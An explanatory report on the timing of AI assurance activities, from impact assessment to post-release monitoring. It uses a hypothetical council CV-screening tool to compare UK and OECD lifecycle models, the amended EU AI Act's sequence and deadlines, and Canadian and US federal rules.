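# When AI systems are assessed, tested, audited and certified: the order of assurance activities from design to retirement

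## The activities, the lifecycle and the ways of fixing a date

AI assurance means gathering evidence on whether an AI system meets stated criteria and passing the result to the people who have to rely on the system. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) keeps a catalogue of methods, the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, which names regulation, standards, ethical guidelines and an organisation's own values as possible sources of criteria. The methods include a questionnaire that a project team fills in before anyone has written code, certification by an independent body, and monitoring after release.

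The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), a plan by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), adopts accountancy's five elements of an assurance engagement: a three-party relationship (between whoever is responsible for the system, the practitioner who checks it and the user who relies on the check), a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a conclusion. The five elements don't include timing, which an auditor of accounts can mostly take for granted because accounts cover a closed year. But developers retrain and update AI systems after release, so an assessor has to know which version a finding concerns and when in the system's life the check took place.

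The example throughout is a hypothetical city council that receives more job applications than its staff can read and buys a tool that scores applicants on their CVs and cover letters. The supplier built the tool on another company's language model.

### What each activity asks, and who does it

In AI governance, the supplier of the CV tool is usually called the provider and the council the deployer. Either may carry out several of the activities below, but some require an outside party.

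| Activity | Question it answers | Evidence it needs | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | What effects might the system have on people, rights or the environment? | A description of the planned use; questionnaires; consultation with people it may affect | Provider or deployer, sometimes an outside auditor |
| Risk assessment | What could go wrong, including for the organisation itself? | Staff workshops, questionnaires, a list of risks and remedies | Provider or deployer |
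| Performance testing | How well does the system do a set task? | Outputs measured against a benchmark | Provider, buyer or test laboratory |
| Formal verification | Does the system provably satisfy a requirement? | A precise specification and a mathematical proof | Provider or specialist consultancy |
| Bias audit | Do the data or the outputs treat a group unfairly? | Input data, and outputs broken down by group | Provider or third-party auditor |
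| Compliance audit | Does the organisation follow its own policies and the law? | Policies, records, interviews | Internal auditor, third party or regulator |
| Conformity assessment | Does the product meet specified requirements? | Reports of tests, inspections or audits | Provider, buyer or independent body |
| Certification | Will an independent body state in writing that a standard is met? | The same reports, and a review of them | Third party only |
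| Impact evaluation | What effects has the system had in use? | Outcomes, a baseline and usually a comparison group | Deployer or specialist evaluators |
| Post-market monitoring | Does the system still work as intended after release? | Data on the system in use | Provider |

How far a result can be trusted depends partly on who did the assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard of two international standards bodies, sorts assessors by their interest in what they assess. The supplier of the CV tool is the first party, and the council, which wants to use the tool, is the second. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the tool as a user. A consultant acting for the supplier and under its control still counts as the first party. The standard lists regulators that protect consumers among the second parties because they represent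 users' interests.

Only a third party can certify. A supplier's own attestation that its product meets the requirements is called a declaration. A buyer such as the council may run tests, according to the matrix of roles in Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment approaches*, but those tests cannot produce a certificate. Accreditation is an authoritative body's attestation that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial. In Britain, that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service.

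Only some definitions of conformity assessment specify when it happens. ISO/IEC defines it as a demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements, at whatever time. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (DSIT, 2024) defines it as an activity that takes place before a product enters the market, but its worked example is a technology company that uses an accredited body to show conformity at the start and then on an ongoing basis. The narrower sense suits product law, which aims to keep unsafe goods off the market. Outside product law, a reader has to check which sense an author intends.

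Impact assessment and impact evaluation are easier to confuse, though assessment is a forecast and evaluation is a study of what happened. Even CDEI used an impact assessment that the Council of Europe was preparing as its example of impact evaluation, because later rounds of the assessment would look back at earlier ones. British policy-making generally separates the two, using the Treasury's Green Book to appraise proposals and its Magenta Book to evaluate results. The UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) describes a revision of the Magenta Book that keeps it aligned with the Green Book.

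Evaluation also differs from technical testing, which the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* expressly excludes. A benchmark might show that the CV tool scores similar applicants alike, but it could not show whether the council now hires better people or hires them sooner. To find out, an evaluator would compare outcomes with and without the tool, for instance by giving it to randomly chosen recruiting teams first and to the rest a few months later.

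### The stages of a system's life

DSIT divides the life of an AI system into seven stages, from scoping to retirement. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, divided it into four phases, which much of the literature still cites. The current text, from May 2024, has a flat list of seven phases.

| UK guidance | OECD, 2019 | OECD, since 2024 |
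|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Design, data and models | Plan and design |
| Data gathering and preparation | Design, data and models | Collect and process data |
| Modelling and design | Design, data and models | Build or adapt models |
| Development | Design, data and models, then verification and validation | Build or adapt models, then test, evaluate, verify and validate |
| Deployment | Deployment | Make available for use/deploy |
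| Live operation and monitoring | Operation and monitoring | Operate and monitor |
| Retirement | No phase of its own | Retire/decommission |

The match is approximate because DSIT lists its stages without defining them. The largest difference is that the OECD gives testing its own phase between building and deployment, whereas DSIT has no testing stage and instead publishes a table of the techniques that suit each stage. The OECD warns that its phases are often iterative and "not necessarily sequential", so its list should not be read as a timetable with a single round of testing shortly before release. The Australian Government's *AI system lifecycle*, which has only three stages (discover, operate, retire), also allows for iteration, and a problem found at any point can mean returning to the requirements, the data or the model.

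In the report that prepared the 2024 change, OECD (2024) judged the flat list clearer than the old one but substantively the same. The change is slightly more significant for timing. In 2019, retirement was a decision that could come at any point during operation. It is now a phase, so a rule can attach duties to it. For the council, those duties would include deciding what to do with several years of applicants' scores.

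### Gate, trigger and cadence

A lifecycle only names periods. A rule that fixes a date within one can do so in three ways.

A gate is a point that a system may not pass until a named activity is complete. Conformity assessment in DSIT's sense is a gate, because the product stays off the market until the assessment is done.

A trigger is an event that makes an activity necessary, whether for the first time or again. The UK government's introductory guide describes a bank that has updated the model it uses to help assess mortgage applications and hires a consultancy to formally verify the new version. The update is the trigger, and because the bank wants the result before the new version goes live, the verification also works as a gate. Many real rules combine the devices in this way.

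A cadence is a fixed interval. The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) gives an example similar to the council's case. A bias audit finds that a CV-screening system may disadvantage disabled or neurodivergent applicants. The buyer goes ahead but sends applicants who declare a disability to manual review, and the supplier promises to repeat the audit every six months.

Each way of fixing a date has a weakness. A gate provides no control over a system that has already passed it. A trigger depends on someone noticing the event, and on agreement about how large a change must be to count. A cadence needs no such judgement, but its dates are fixed regardless of what developers do. A supplier that audits in January and July and replaces its model in February can leave five months of decisions based on an audit of a different system.

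The usual interval also has more to do with office routine than with how AI systems behave. In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, a policy paper from a University of Tokyo study group, Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) treat a year as the normal period for auditing an organisation's internal controls, for the practical reason that it lines up with other audits. They allow for a different frequency where the technology changes quickly or the risk warrants it. They also describe something close to a trigger, where a system whose function changes goes back through the steps from planning to testing, depending on the scale of the change.

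### Which orders are fixed and which are chosen

Some assurance activities must follow a fixed order, whatever a legislator or manager would prefer. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the basic sequence. First, someone states the requirements. An assessor then tests, inspects or audits the object, and someone decides whether the evidence shows that the object meets the requirements. Only after that decision can anyone issue an attestation, such as a certificate. A test is therefore not an attestation, though it provides a basis on which someone else may issue one. Once an attestation has been issued, periodic checks, known as surveillance, support its continuing validity.

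Criteria have to be set before testing, because parties who choose a threshold after seeing the score can find one to support either verdict. In another example from the recruitment guidance, a supplier tells a buyer that its interview transcription tool is 97% accurate for native English speakers. The buyer's own benchmark, taken from human transcribers, is 90%. The tool reaches 95% on recordings that include non-native speakers. This is below the supplier's figure, but the purchase goes ahead because the tool beat the benchmark the buyer already had.

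Strictly, a team needs criteria only to judge a test's result. ISO/IEC defines testing as determining a characteristic by a set procedure, so the team can measure error rates before anyone has decided which rates are acceptable. An audit, however, establishes how far something meets specified requirements, and ISO/IEC notes that these must exist before the audit starts.

The effects of an AI system can be evaluated only once it is in use, but part of the work belongs much earlier. Under the UK government's evaluation guidance, evaluators should document business as usual before the AI is introduced, so that they can compare the two later. If the council never recorded how long its staff took to shortlist, or whom they shortlisted, it would have to reconstruct the comparison from whatever files survive. Statistical methods can help when an organisation has already rolled a tool out, but they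 require enough good data to build a comparison group.

When to involve an outside auditor is a matter of choice. Ema and colleagues note that internal auditors can work in any phase, including planning, while external audits of systems mostly come after development. They see a case for external audits to cover planning and proof of concept too, because it is worth auditing whether a service is appropriate and whether it should have been built at all. An outsider can also examine those phases retrospectively, but only as well as the records allow. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists poor access to information about systems among the barriers that assurance firms already face.

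Involving an auditor early can also compromise its independence. In the introductory guide's example of a bias audit, the third-party auditor finds that a recruitment model favours candidates from a certain area and then helps the developers correct it. The help is useful, but if the same auditor later assessed the corrected model, it would be partly judging its own work.

Governance documents also focus more on the later stages. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI lifecycle stages* reports that when a language model sorted such documents by lifecycle stage, mentions of risk were most frequent at deployment and operation. Counting mentions is a crude measure and does not show when the documents require anyone to act. Still, the nature of assurance work does not explain the pattern, because an impact assessment or a check of training data can take place long before release.

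### Three lifecycles, three meanings of "before deployment"

The council's tool has at least three histories, although the stages above suggest a single system with one. The UK government's introductory guide distinguishes an AI model from the AI system that makes it usable, using GPT-4 and ChatGPT as examples, and distinguishes both from the wider operational context in which an organisation makes decisions. It also shows development and deployment as two intersecting lifecycles, one for building a system and one for putting a system into use, whether bought or built in-house. The Alan Turing Institute's *Project lifecycle* similarly divides a single project into project design, model development and system deployment.

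Suppose the model developer releases its language model in January, the supplier puts the CV tool on sale in June, and the council scores its first applicants in November. A rule that requires a bias audit "before deployment" could mean before any of these three dates. The OECD's phase "make available for use/deploy" covers both the supplier's release in June and the council's start in November, so it does not settle which date applies.

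Apart from the legal steps EU law would require for such a tool, the dates differ in what an assessor could learn. In January the developer can test the model's general behaviour, but it may not know that anyone will use it to rank job applicants. By June the supplier can run sample CVs through the finished tool and compare scores across groups, but it does not yet have details of the council's vacancies, its applicants or the score below which the council will stop reading CVs. The council can examine all of these in November, though by then it has probably signed a contract and has less power to insist on changes.

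For that reason, the recruitment guidance sets out a separate lifecycle for the buyer, which begins before there is a system to test. Before inviting bids, the buyer decides what the tool is for and carries out an impact assessment. During procurement, it asks suppliers for evidence such as bias audits and performance tests, and checks whether their assessments reveal risks that its own missed. It carries out further checks once the tool is in use. An impact assessment can therefore come early in the buyer's lifecycle but months after the supplier fixed the design.

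A change in one of the three lifecycles can also affect the others. If the developer issues a new version of the language model the following March, the supplier's product changes as soon as the supplier adopts that version, but the council may see the same screen and the same scores out of a hundred. A clause in the council's contract that requires a fresh bias audit after every model change will work only if the developer tells the supplier about such changes and the supplier has to report them to the council.

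## The order set by the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), reserves its longest sequence of assurance activities for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, if that product needs an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. The second is to be used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, law enforcement and employment. The listed purposes include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the council's CV tool would be high-risk if the council were in an EU member state. A provider can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work, unless the system profiles individuals, as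 a tool that scores applicants does.

These duties have no practical effect yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The full sequence applies only if the council's calendar runs in 2028 and 2029. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, sets out the amended Act in full. Under the amended Act, the CV tool would then go through these steps.

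| Date | Step | Who acts | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Risk management starts (Art. 9); quality system in place (Art. 17) | Supplier | None |
| February to April 2028 | Optional trial on real applicants (Art. 60) | Supplier and a partner employer | Authority approves the plan |
| May 2028 | Technical documentation (Art. 11), then conformity assessment (Art. 43) | Supplier | None |
| Early June 2028 | Declaration, CE marking, registration (Arts 47–49) | Supplier | None |
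| Late June 2028 | Tool goes on sale | Supplier | None |
| October 2028 | Fundamental rights impact assessment (Art. 27); registration of the use (Art. 49) | Council | Authority receives the result |
| November 2028 | First applicants scored | Council | None |
| From then on | Monitoring (Art. 72); incident reports (Art. 73) | Supplier, with data from the council | Authority receives incident reports |
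| March 2029 | New language model; new conformity assessment if the change is substantial | Supplier | None |

The developer of the language model has separate duties for general-purpose models.

### From design to sale

Risk management comes first and continues for as long as the system exists. Under Article 9, the supplier identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adopts measures against them. It repeats this process when data from live use reveal new risks. The supplier may test at any point in development but must test before the system goes on sale, and must define the metrics and thresholds before testing. The Act does not set the thresholds. Unless a technical standard does, the supplier decides, for example, what gap between men's and women's scores is too large.

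Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for the whole organisation. The procedures cover tests before, during and after development, and how the firm will handle modifications. They also state how often staff will run the tests, which the provider decides for itself. Small and medium-sized firms may meet some of these requirements in simplified form.

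Before the sale, the supplier also has to complete the technical documentation, which includes signed and dated test reports, a description of any planned changes, and the plan for post-market monitoring. The supplier must therefore decide, before any customer has used the tool, how to monitor it. The European Commission originally had the power to impose a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus replaced that power with a duty to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

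Article 60 allows the supplier to try the tool on real applicants before release. The supplier submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale. If the authority hasn't replied within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law doesn't recognise tacit approval. Applicants must give informed consent, and the employer must be able to disregard or reverse the tool's output. A trial may last six months, with one extension of up to six more. The council could be the partner in such a trial, which would let it find problems while the supplier could still redesign the tool, but the Act doesn't require either of them to arrange one.

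The conformity assessment comes next. For a CV tool, the supplier checks its own work under the internal control procedure in Annex VI of the Act. It verifies that its quality system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the high-risk requirements, and verifies that the design process and monitoring arrangements match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking, and registers itself and the tool in an EU database.

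### When an outside body has to take part

According to *Article 43*, a page of the European Commission's online service desk for the Act, providers of systems in seven of the eight Annex III areas, including employment, use internal control, which involves no outside body. In the eighth area, biometrics, which includes remote facial recognition, providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that create a legal presumption of compliance) or common specifications (the Commission's substitute for them). If neither exists, or the provider has applied a standard only in part, it must go to a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

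AI in products follows the procedure in the relevant product law. If a medical device already needs assessment by a notified body, that assessment also covers its AI. Under the Omnibus, where product law offers an alternative to outside assessment, a manufacturer doesn't have to choose outside assessment just because its product contains high-risk AI. However, a manufacturer that does its own assessment must have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

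A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I system, and the body can renew it only after a reassessment. The body also audits the provider's quality system periodically. When the provider plans a change that could affect compliance, the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

None of this applies to the supplier of the CV tool. Its self-assessment has no expiry date, and the supplier itself decides whether a change is large enough to require another. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III systems, which could narrow the difference, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

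### What the council does before first use

The council's role begins after it buys the tool. As a public body, it must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using it. Private firms that provide public services must also do this, as must anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A supermarket chain that bought the same tool to hire cashiers would not have to.

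The council describes how and how often it will use the tool, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms they might suffer, how staff will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how applicants can complain. It may reuse an earlier assessment from a similar case or one made by the supplier. Where its data protection impact assessment already covers a point, the Omnibus allows the council to refer to that document or copy the passage. The council then notifies the authority of the result and registers its use of the tool in the EU database. Because the registration includes a summary of the findings, the assessment has to come before registration as well as before use. The council may not use the tool if the supplier has not registered it.

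By October 2028 the tool has been on sale for four months. The assessment can still change the cut-off score, the number of CVs that staff read themselves or the complaints procedure, and it could persuade the council to abandon the purchase. It is unlikely to change what the model learned from its training data. The supplier's risk management has to cover rights from the start, but not for the council's specific use. The council sends its result to the authority, but the Act doesn't require it to wait for approval.

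If the supplier skips the optional trial, no independent party has to examine the CV tool before its first live decision. Everyone with a duty to assess it before then also has an interest in selling or using it. The authority can investigate later, and the documentation exists partly to make that possible.

### Monitoring and incident deadlines

After release, the supplier must actively collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its life. Only the council can provide some of this data. The council must also monitor the tool according to the supplier's instructions. Bias is hard to check for if neither of them may look at applicants' ethnicity or health. The Omnibus has loosened this restriction by allowing users of high-risk systems, as well as providers, to process such data under strict safeguards where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it does not require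 them to.

The Act requires suppliers to report serious incidents to the authority. These include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, which is the part that matters for recruitment. If the council's staff discover on 5 February 2029 that the tool has been marking down women who took maternity leave, the council must tell the supplier immediately. The supplier must report once it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it, "or, where applicable, the deployer", became aware of the incident. If the 15 days run from the council's discovery, the report is due by 20 February.

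A provider must report a death within ten days, and a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement within two. A widespread infringement is roughly one that harms people in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, so a provider that wants to patch the system overnight may have to report first.

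All these deadlines depend on somebody recognising an incident. A rejected applicant rarely knows how the tool scored anyone else, so a pattern of discrimination may be visible only to someone who compares many decisions.

### When an update sends the tool back

The Act requires a new conformity assessment mainly when a system is substantially modified. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after release that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. The new assessment is required even if the provider sells no further copies and an existing customer keeps using the system.

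A change planned in advance does not require a new conformity assessment. Article 43 exempts changes to systems that "continue to learn" after release, if the provider determined those changes at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3 is looser: it excludes any foreseen or planned change, for any kind of system, and doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. A provider that replaces one language model with another has to rely on Article 3, because the system isn't learning by itself.

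Suppose that in May 2028 the supplier of the CV tool wrote in its documentation that it would adopt any new version of the language model that reached a stated accuracy and kept the gap in scores between groups below a stated limit. If the version of March 2029 passes both tests, the supplier can install it without a new assessment. If it fails, releasing it would fall outside the plan and affect compliance, so the supplier would need a new assessment first. If the supplier wrote only that it "may update the underlying model from time to time", it is unclear under the Act whether that counts as a plan. Accepting it as one would exempt almost any update from reassessment, which can hardly be the purpose of a rule that requires it.

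A new assessment can build on earlier tests. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper in a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, cites the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unchanged. The paper also notes that the modified system counts as a new one. The council's rights assessment is due at "first use", but Article 27 does not settle whether installing a substantially modified tool is a first use that requires a new assessment. The council must in any case update its existing assessment if elements such as the affected groups or the risks have changed.

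### Where the line is unclear

Schnurr tests the definition with his own example of a CV-screening tool. A retailer buys a tool that its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Unless the vendor had anticipated all these changes, they are probably substantial, and the retailer becomes the provider of the modified tool and must carry out its own conformity assessment. Under the Omnibus, the vendor must then supply documentation, disclose known failures and give the retailer technical access for testing. Regulators can fine the vendor if it refuses.

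He then isolates smaller changes and leaves each of them open.

| Change | Reason to treat it as substantial | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | More people, and jobs that the vendor did not assess | Still recruitment, with no technical change |
| It retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups | Same kind of data; routine maintenance |
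| It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | The risks may change | The vendor's own settings allow it |
| The vendor installs a newer language model | Accuracy changes significantly | The vendor may have planned for it |

The Act defines a tool's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales materials and documentation, so a tool assessed only for entry-level jobs has arguably changed purpose once it ranks candidates for regional manager. A vendor that provides a slider for the scoring weights can hardly claim that it did not foresee anyone moving it, although it may not have tested every setting. Retraining is the hardest case to judge. Each round may shift the results only slightly, but after ten rounds the tool may differ considerably from the one the vendor assessed, even though no single change looked substantial.

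The definition also works badly when systems depend on one another, because it covers changes to a particular system and not risks that arise from the connections between systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery, a second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set the alarm thresholds on the ward. The provider of the first system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so no new assessment is needed. The recalibration improves accuracy for elderly patients, but the other two systems now receive scores on a different scale from the one on which their makers validated them, and the ward alarm may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

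Schnurr observes that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to write the plan in the initial assessment, because the plan determines which later changes are exempt. For a biometric system under certificate, a notified body can challenge a plan that is too broad. But the supplier of a CV tool writes and approves the plan itself, and later judges whether an update stays within it.

### Why the dates moved

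The high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The Omnibus delayed them by sixteen months for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027, and by twelve months for Annex I systems, to 2 August 2028. In the Omnibus's recitals, the European Union attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities and their arrangements for conformity assessment. Under the original dates, companies would have had to comply at higher cost and with less certainty about what was required.

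The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to national officials, describes the more flexible start date that the Commission first proposed. The high-risk rules would have applied once the Commission confirmed that enough standards and guidelines were available, and no later than the present dates. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Suppliers can plan around a fixed date, but the rules will then apply even if the standards are not ready.

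The case for the delay is strongest for systems that need an outside assessor. A provider can't obtain a certificate until a member state has designated a notified body to issue it, and without harmonised standards, providers of biometric systems can't assess their own systems instead, just when outside assessors are scarcest. The case is weaker for the CV tool, because its supplier needs no notified body and, according to the same presentation, harmonised standards are voluntary and providers can comply without them. Still, a supplier without a standard would have to decide alone what the Act means by appropriate accuracy, and could learn years later that a regulator disagreed.

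The delay also affects articles it does not name. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter of the Act that covers monitoring and incident reporting. But until the classification rules apply, no system legally counts as high-risk. The European Commission accepts that duties elsewhere in the Act therefore have no practical effect yet, so the fifteen-day deadline for reporting serious incidents currently applies to nobody.

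### Systems already on the market

The postponement also changes which older systems the high-risk rules cover. Under the amended Article 111, the rules apply to a system released before a cut-off date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. The cut-off used to be 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. It now follows the new application dates, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, so it is sixteen months later for Annex III systems and two years later for Annex I systems.

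Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, the exemption also covers later sales. A supplier that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off can keep selling others of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. If the CV tool had gone on sale in June 2027 instead of June 2028, a private employer could buy it in 2031 and neither party would have any obligations under the high-risk rules. The council's position would be different because systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, although the Act doesn't specify how this applies to a product sold to both councils and supermarkets.

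The objection is that the rule rewards suppliers for releasing early and then leaving their products alone. A company that released an unfair tool in 2027 can keep selling it unchanged, but if it redesigns the tool to make it fairer, it may have to go through the whole sequence. A reasonable defence is that manufacturers designed these systems under the old rules, and requiring them all to pass a conformity assessment on the same day would have overwhelmed the authorities and assessors whose late arrival caused the delay. Other laws still apply, including the bans on discrimination in hiring. A tool built on another company's language model probably can't stay unchanged for long, because developers withdraw old versions. The exemption is likely to last longest for simple scoring models that a supplier runs itself and has no need to change.

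How long older systems stay exempt depends on what counts as a significant change in design, and whether that differs from a substantial modification. On its service desk, the European Commission (2025) combined the two terms as "significant modifications". Recital 177 of the original Act treats them as equivalent in substance, and the Omnibus left that recital in place, so the better reading is that one test covers both. That test is awkward to apply to older systems because a substantial modification is one that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee, and these systems never had such an assessment. Their suppliers can't point to a plan that exempts the next update, and may face a stricter test than competitors that went through the full procedure.

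It is also unclear how changes of purpose are treated. A supplier that starts to market an old recruitment tool for deciding promotions, without altering its code, has changed the tool's purpose but not its design. Article 111 mentions only design, whereas recital 177 mentions both. The new recital 39 refers in one sentence to a design that "remains unchanged" and in another to a "significant change", but most software updates fall somewhere between the two. The recital also refers to individual units, a term that comes from physical goods and fits poorly with a web service that every customer reaches through the same address.

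In the earlier version of the calendar, the language model would change in March 2028, three months after the cut-off. If that change is significant, the supplier must complete the full sequence, including the conformity assessment, more than two years before the August 2030 deadline for public authorities. Otherwise, the council can wait until that deadline for a rights assessment of a tool it has used since November 2027.

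### The guidelines so far

Guidance could settle some of this, but the Commission has been late here as well. Its guidelines on classification were due by 2 February 2026, and it published a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. Comments were open until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The draft helps a supplier decide whether its system is high-risk, but it doesn't explain how to comply or when to reassess. The part on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), leaves the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. None of these texts will be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

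Guidelines on substantial modification were still being prepared when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. He recommends criteria for when a change affects compliance, a typology of changes to models, safeguards and human oversight, and lists of example changes that do and do not count as substantial, like those in European guidance on medical device software. He also suggests drawing on the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products that defines substantial modification almost identically. Applying that guidance involves checking whether a software update introduces risks that the original assessment did not anticipate.

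The Omnibus sets a date of 1 August 2027 for guidance on the overlap with product law and a date one month later for the monitoring template, but it sets no date for guidance on substantial modification. A supplier that wants to sell its tool in June 2028 has to settle its list of planned changes by the time it assesses the tool in May, so it can't use guidance published after that to prepare the list.

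## Gates, deadlines and repeat assessments in other laws

Several rules outside the EU already apply to tools like the council's. Most put a gate before first use, as the AI Act will from December 2027. They differ on when use begins, how long an assessment stays current and which changes require a new one.

### Canada: one assessment, done twice

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments that use software to make or support decisions affecting people's rights, privileges or interests. It has applied to new systems since April 2020, and the government last amended it on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting an American risk framework to Canada, also gives this deadline.

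The central step is the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* advises departments to complete it at the start of the design phase and again before production, to check that the answers still match what the developers built. The department publishes the second version. The score assigns the system one of four impact levels, and that level determines most of the remaining duties.

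The second round can change the result. Suppose a system scores 90 of the 169 available risk points at the design stage, or 53%, which is Level III. If the planned safeguards score at least 60 of the 75 mitigation points, the formula takes 15% off the risk score, leaving 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. If the developers later drop a few safeguards and the mitigation score falls to 58, the deduction no longer applies and the system returns to Level III. Human intervention becomes mandatory at that level, according to Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a consultancy's guide to the amended directive.

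From Level II upwards, the department must also publish a peer review, or a plain-language summary of one, before production. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* places the review after the privacy assessment, when the impact and security assessments are at least under way. The review should start early enough for developers to fix what the reviewers find, but late enough for the reviewers to examine the system that will actually run. The guide suggests allowing one to three months. If the reviewers find that the questionnaire needs correcting, they should stop until the department has dealt with the problem, because corrected answers could change the system's level and therefore its requirements.

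Levels II and III require only one expert, while Level IV requires at least two independent reports. The department chooses the reviewers, may pay them, and can reject their recommendations if it explains why. Each report should record the model version, which lets later readers check whether the review still applies to the system in use.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines a system as in production once it affects real clients, including in a small pilot whose outputs contribute to decisions. Running the software on sample data doesn't count. The guide's examples of covered systems include a résumé-screening tool that filters candidates for interview, even if an official makes the final choice. A Canadian department that wanted to try the council's tool on 200 real applicants would therefore need to publish its assessment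 first.

After launch, the department reviews the assessment on a schedule it sets itself, and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV, or those that affect many people, but gives no maximum interval. The scope guide offers examples of changes on either side of the line:

| Significant modification | Not significant |
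|---|---|
| Upgrading the system's analytical capabilities | Regular maintenance and security patches |
| Changing which clients it affects | Moving it unchanged to another host |
| Using it for a related or different service | Retraining that doesn't significantly affect its capabilities or functioning |

A significant modification calls for a new assessment, which then shows whether other requirements have changed. The guide does not specify whether the peer review must be repeated if the level stays the same. It also leaves the department to decide whether a round of retraining was significant. To check that decision, an assessor would need the versions of the model from before and after retraining. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* helped with this by requiring departments to keep all released versions of proprietary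 components.

### US federal agencies: a gate with several ways round it

The Executive Office of the President's Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets a similar sequence for US federal agencies, but only for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, such as those on someone's access to employment or credit.

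Before deployment, the agency tests the system under conditions that reflect its expected use. An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model may query the service and observe the outputs, or give the supplier test data and get the results. The agency also completes an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on civil rights. Someone in the agency who took no part in development then reviews the assessment, and a named official must receive the reviewer's comments before signing to accept the risk.

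The assessment must include a timetable for reassessment, which the agency chooses, and set out what the agency will do after a significant modification. The memorandum defines this as an update to the application, or to the context of its use, that meaningfully alters the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The American definition depends on whether people can still rely on the old evidence, which is closer to what an assessor needs to know than Canada's examples, which mostly concern changes in the system or its use.

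Between assessments, agencies must monitor the system through tests and periodic human review, where feasible. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices for high-impact systems, and must safely stop using any system that doesn't comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that some agencies missed the deadline.

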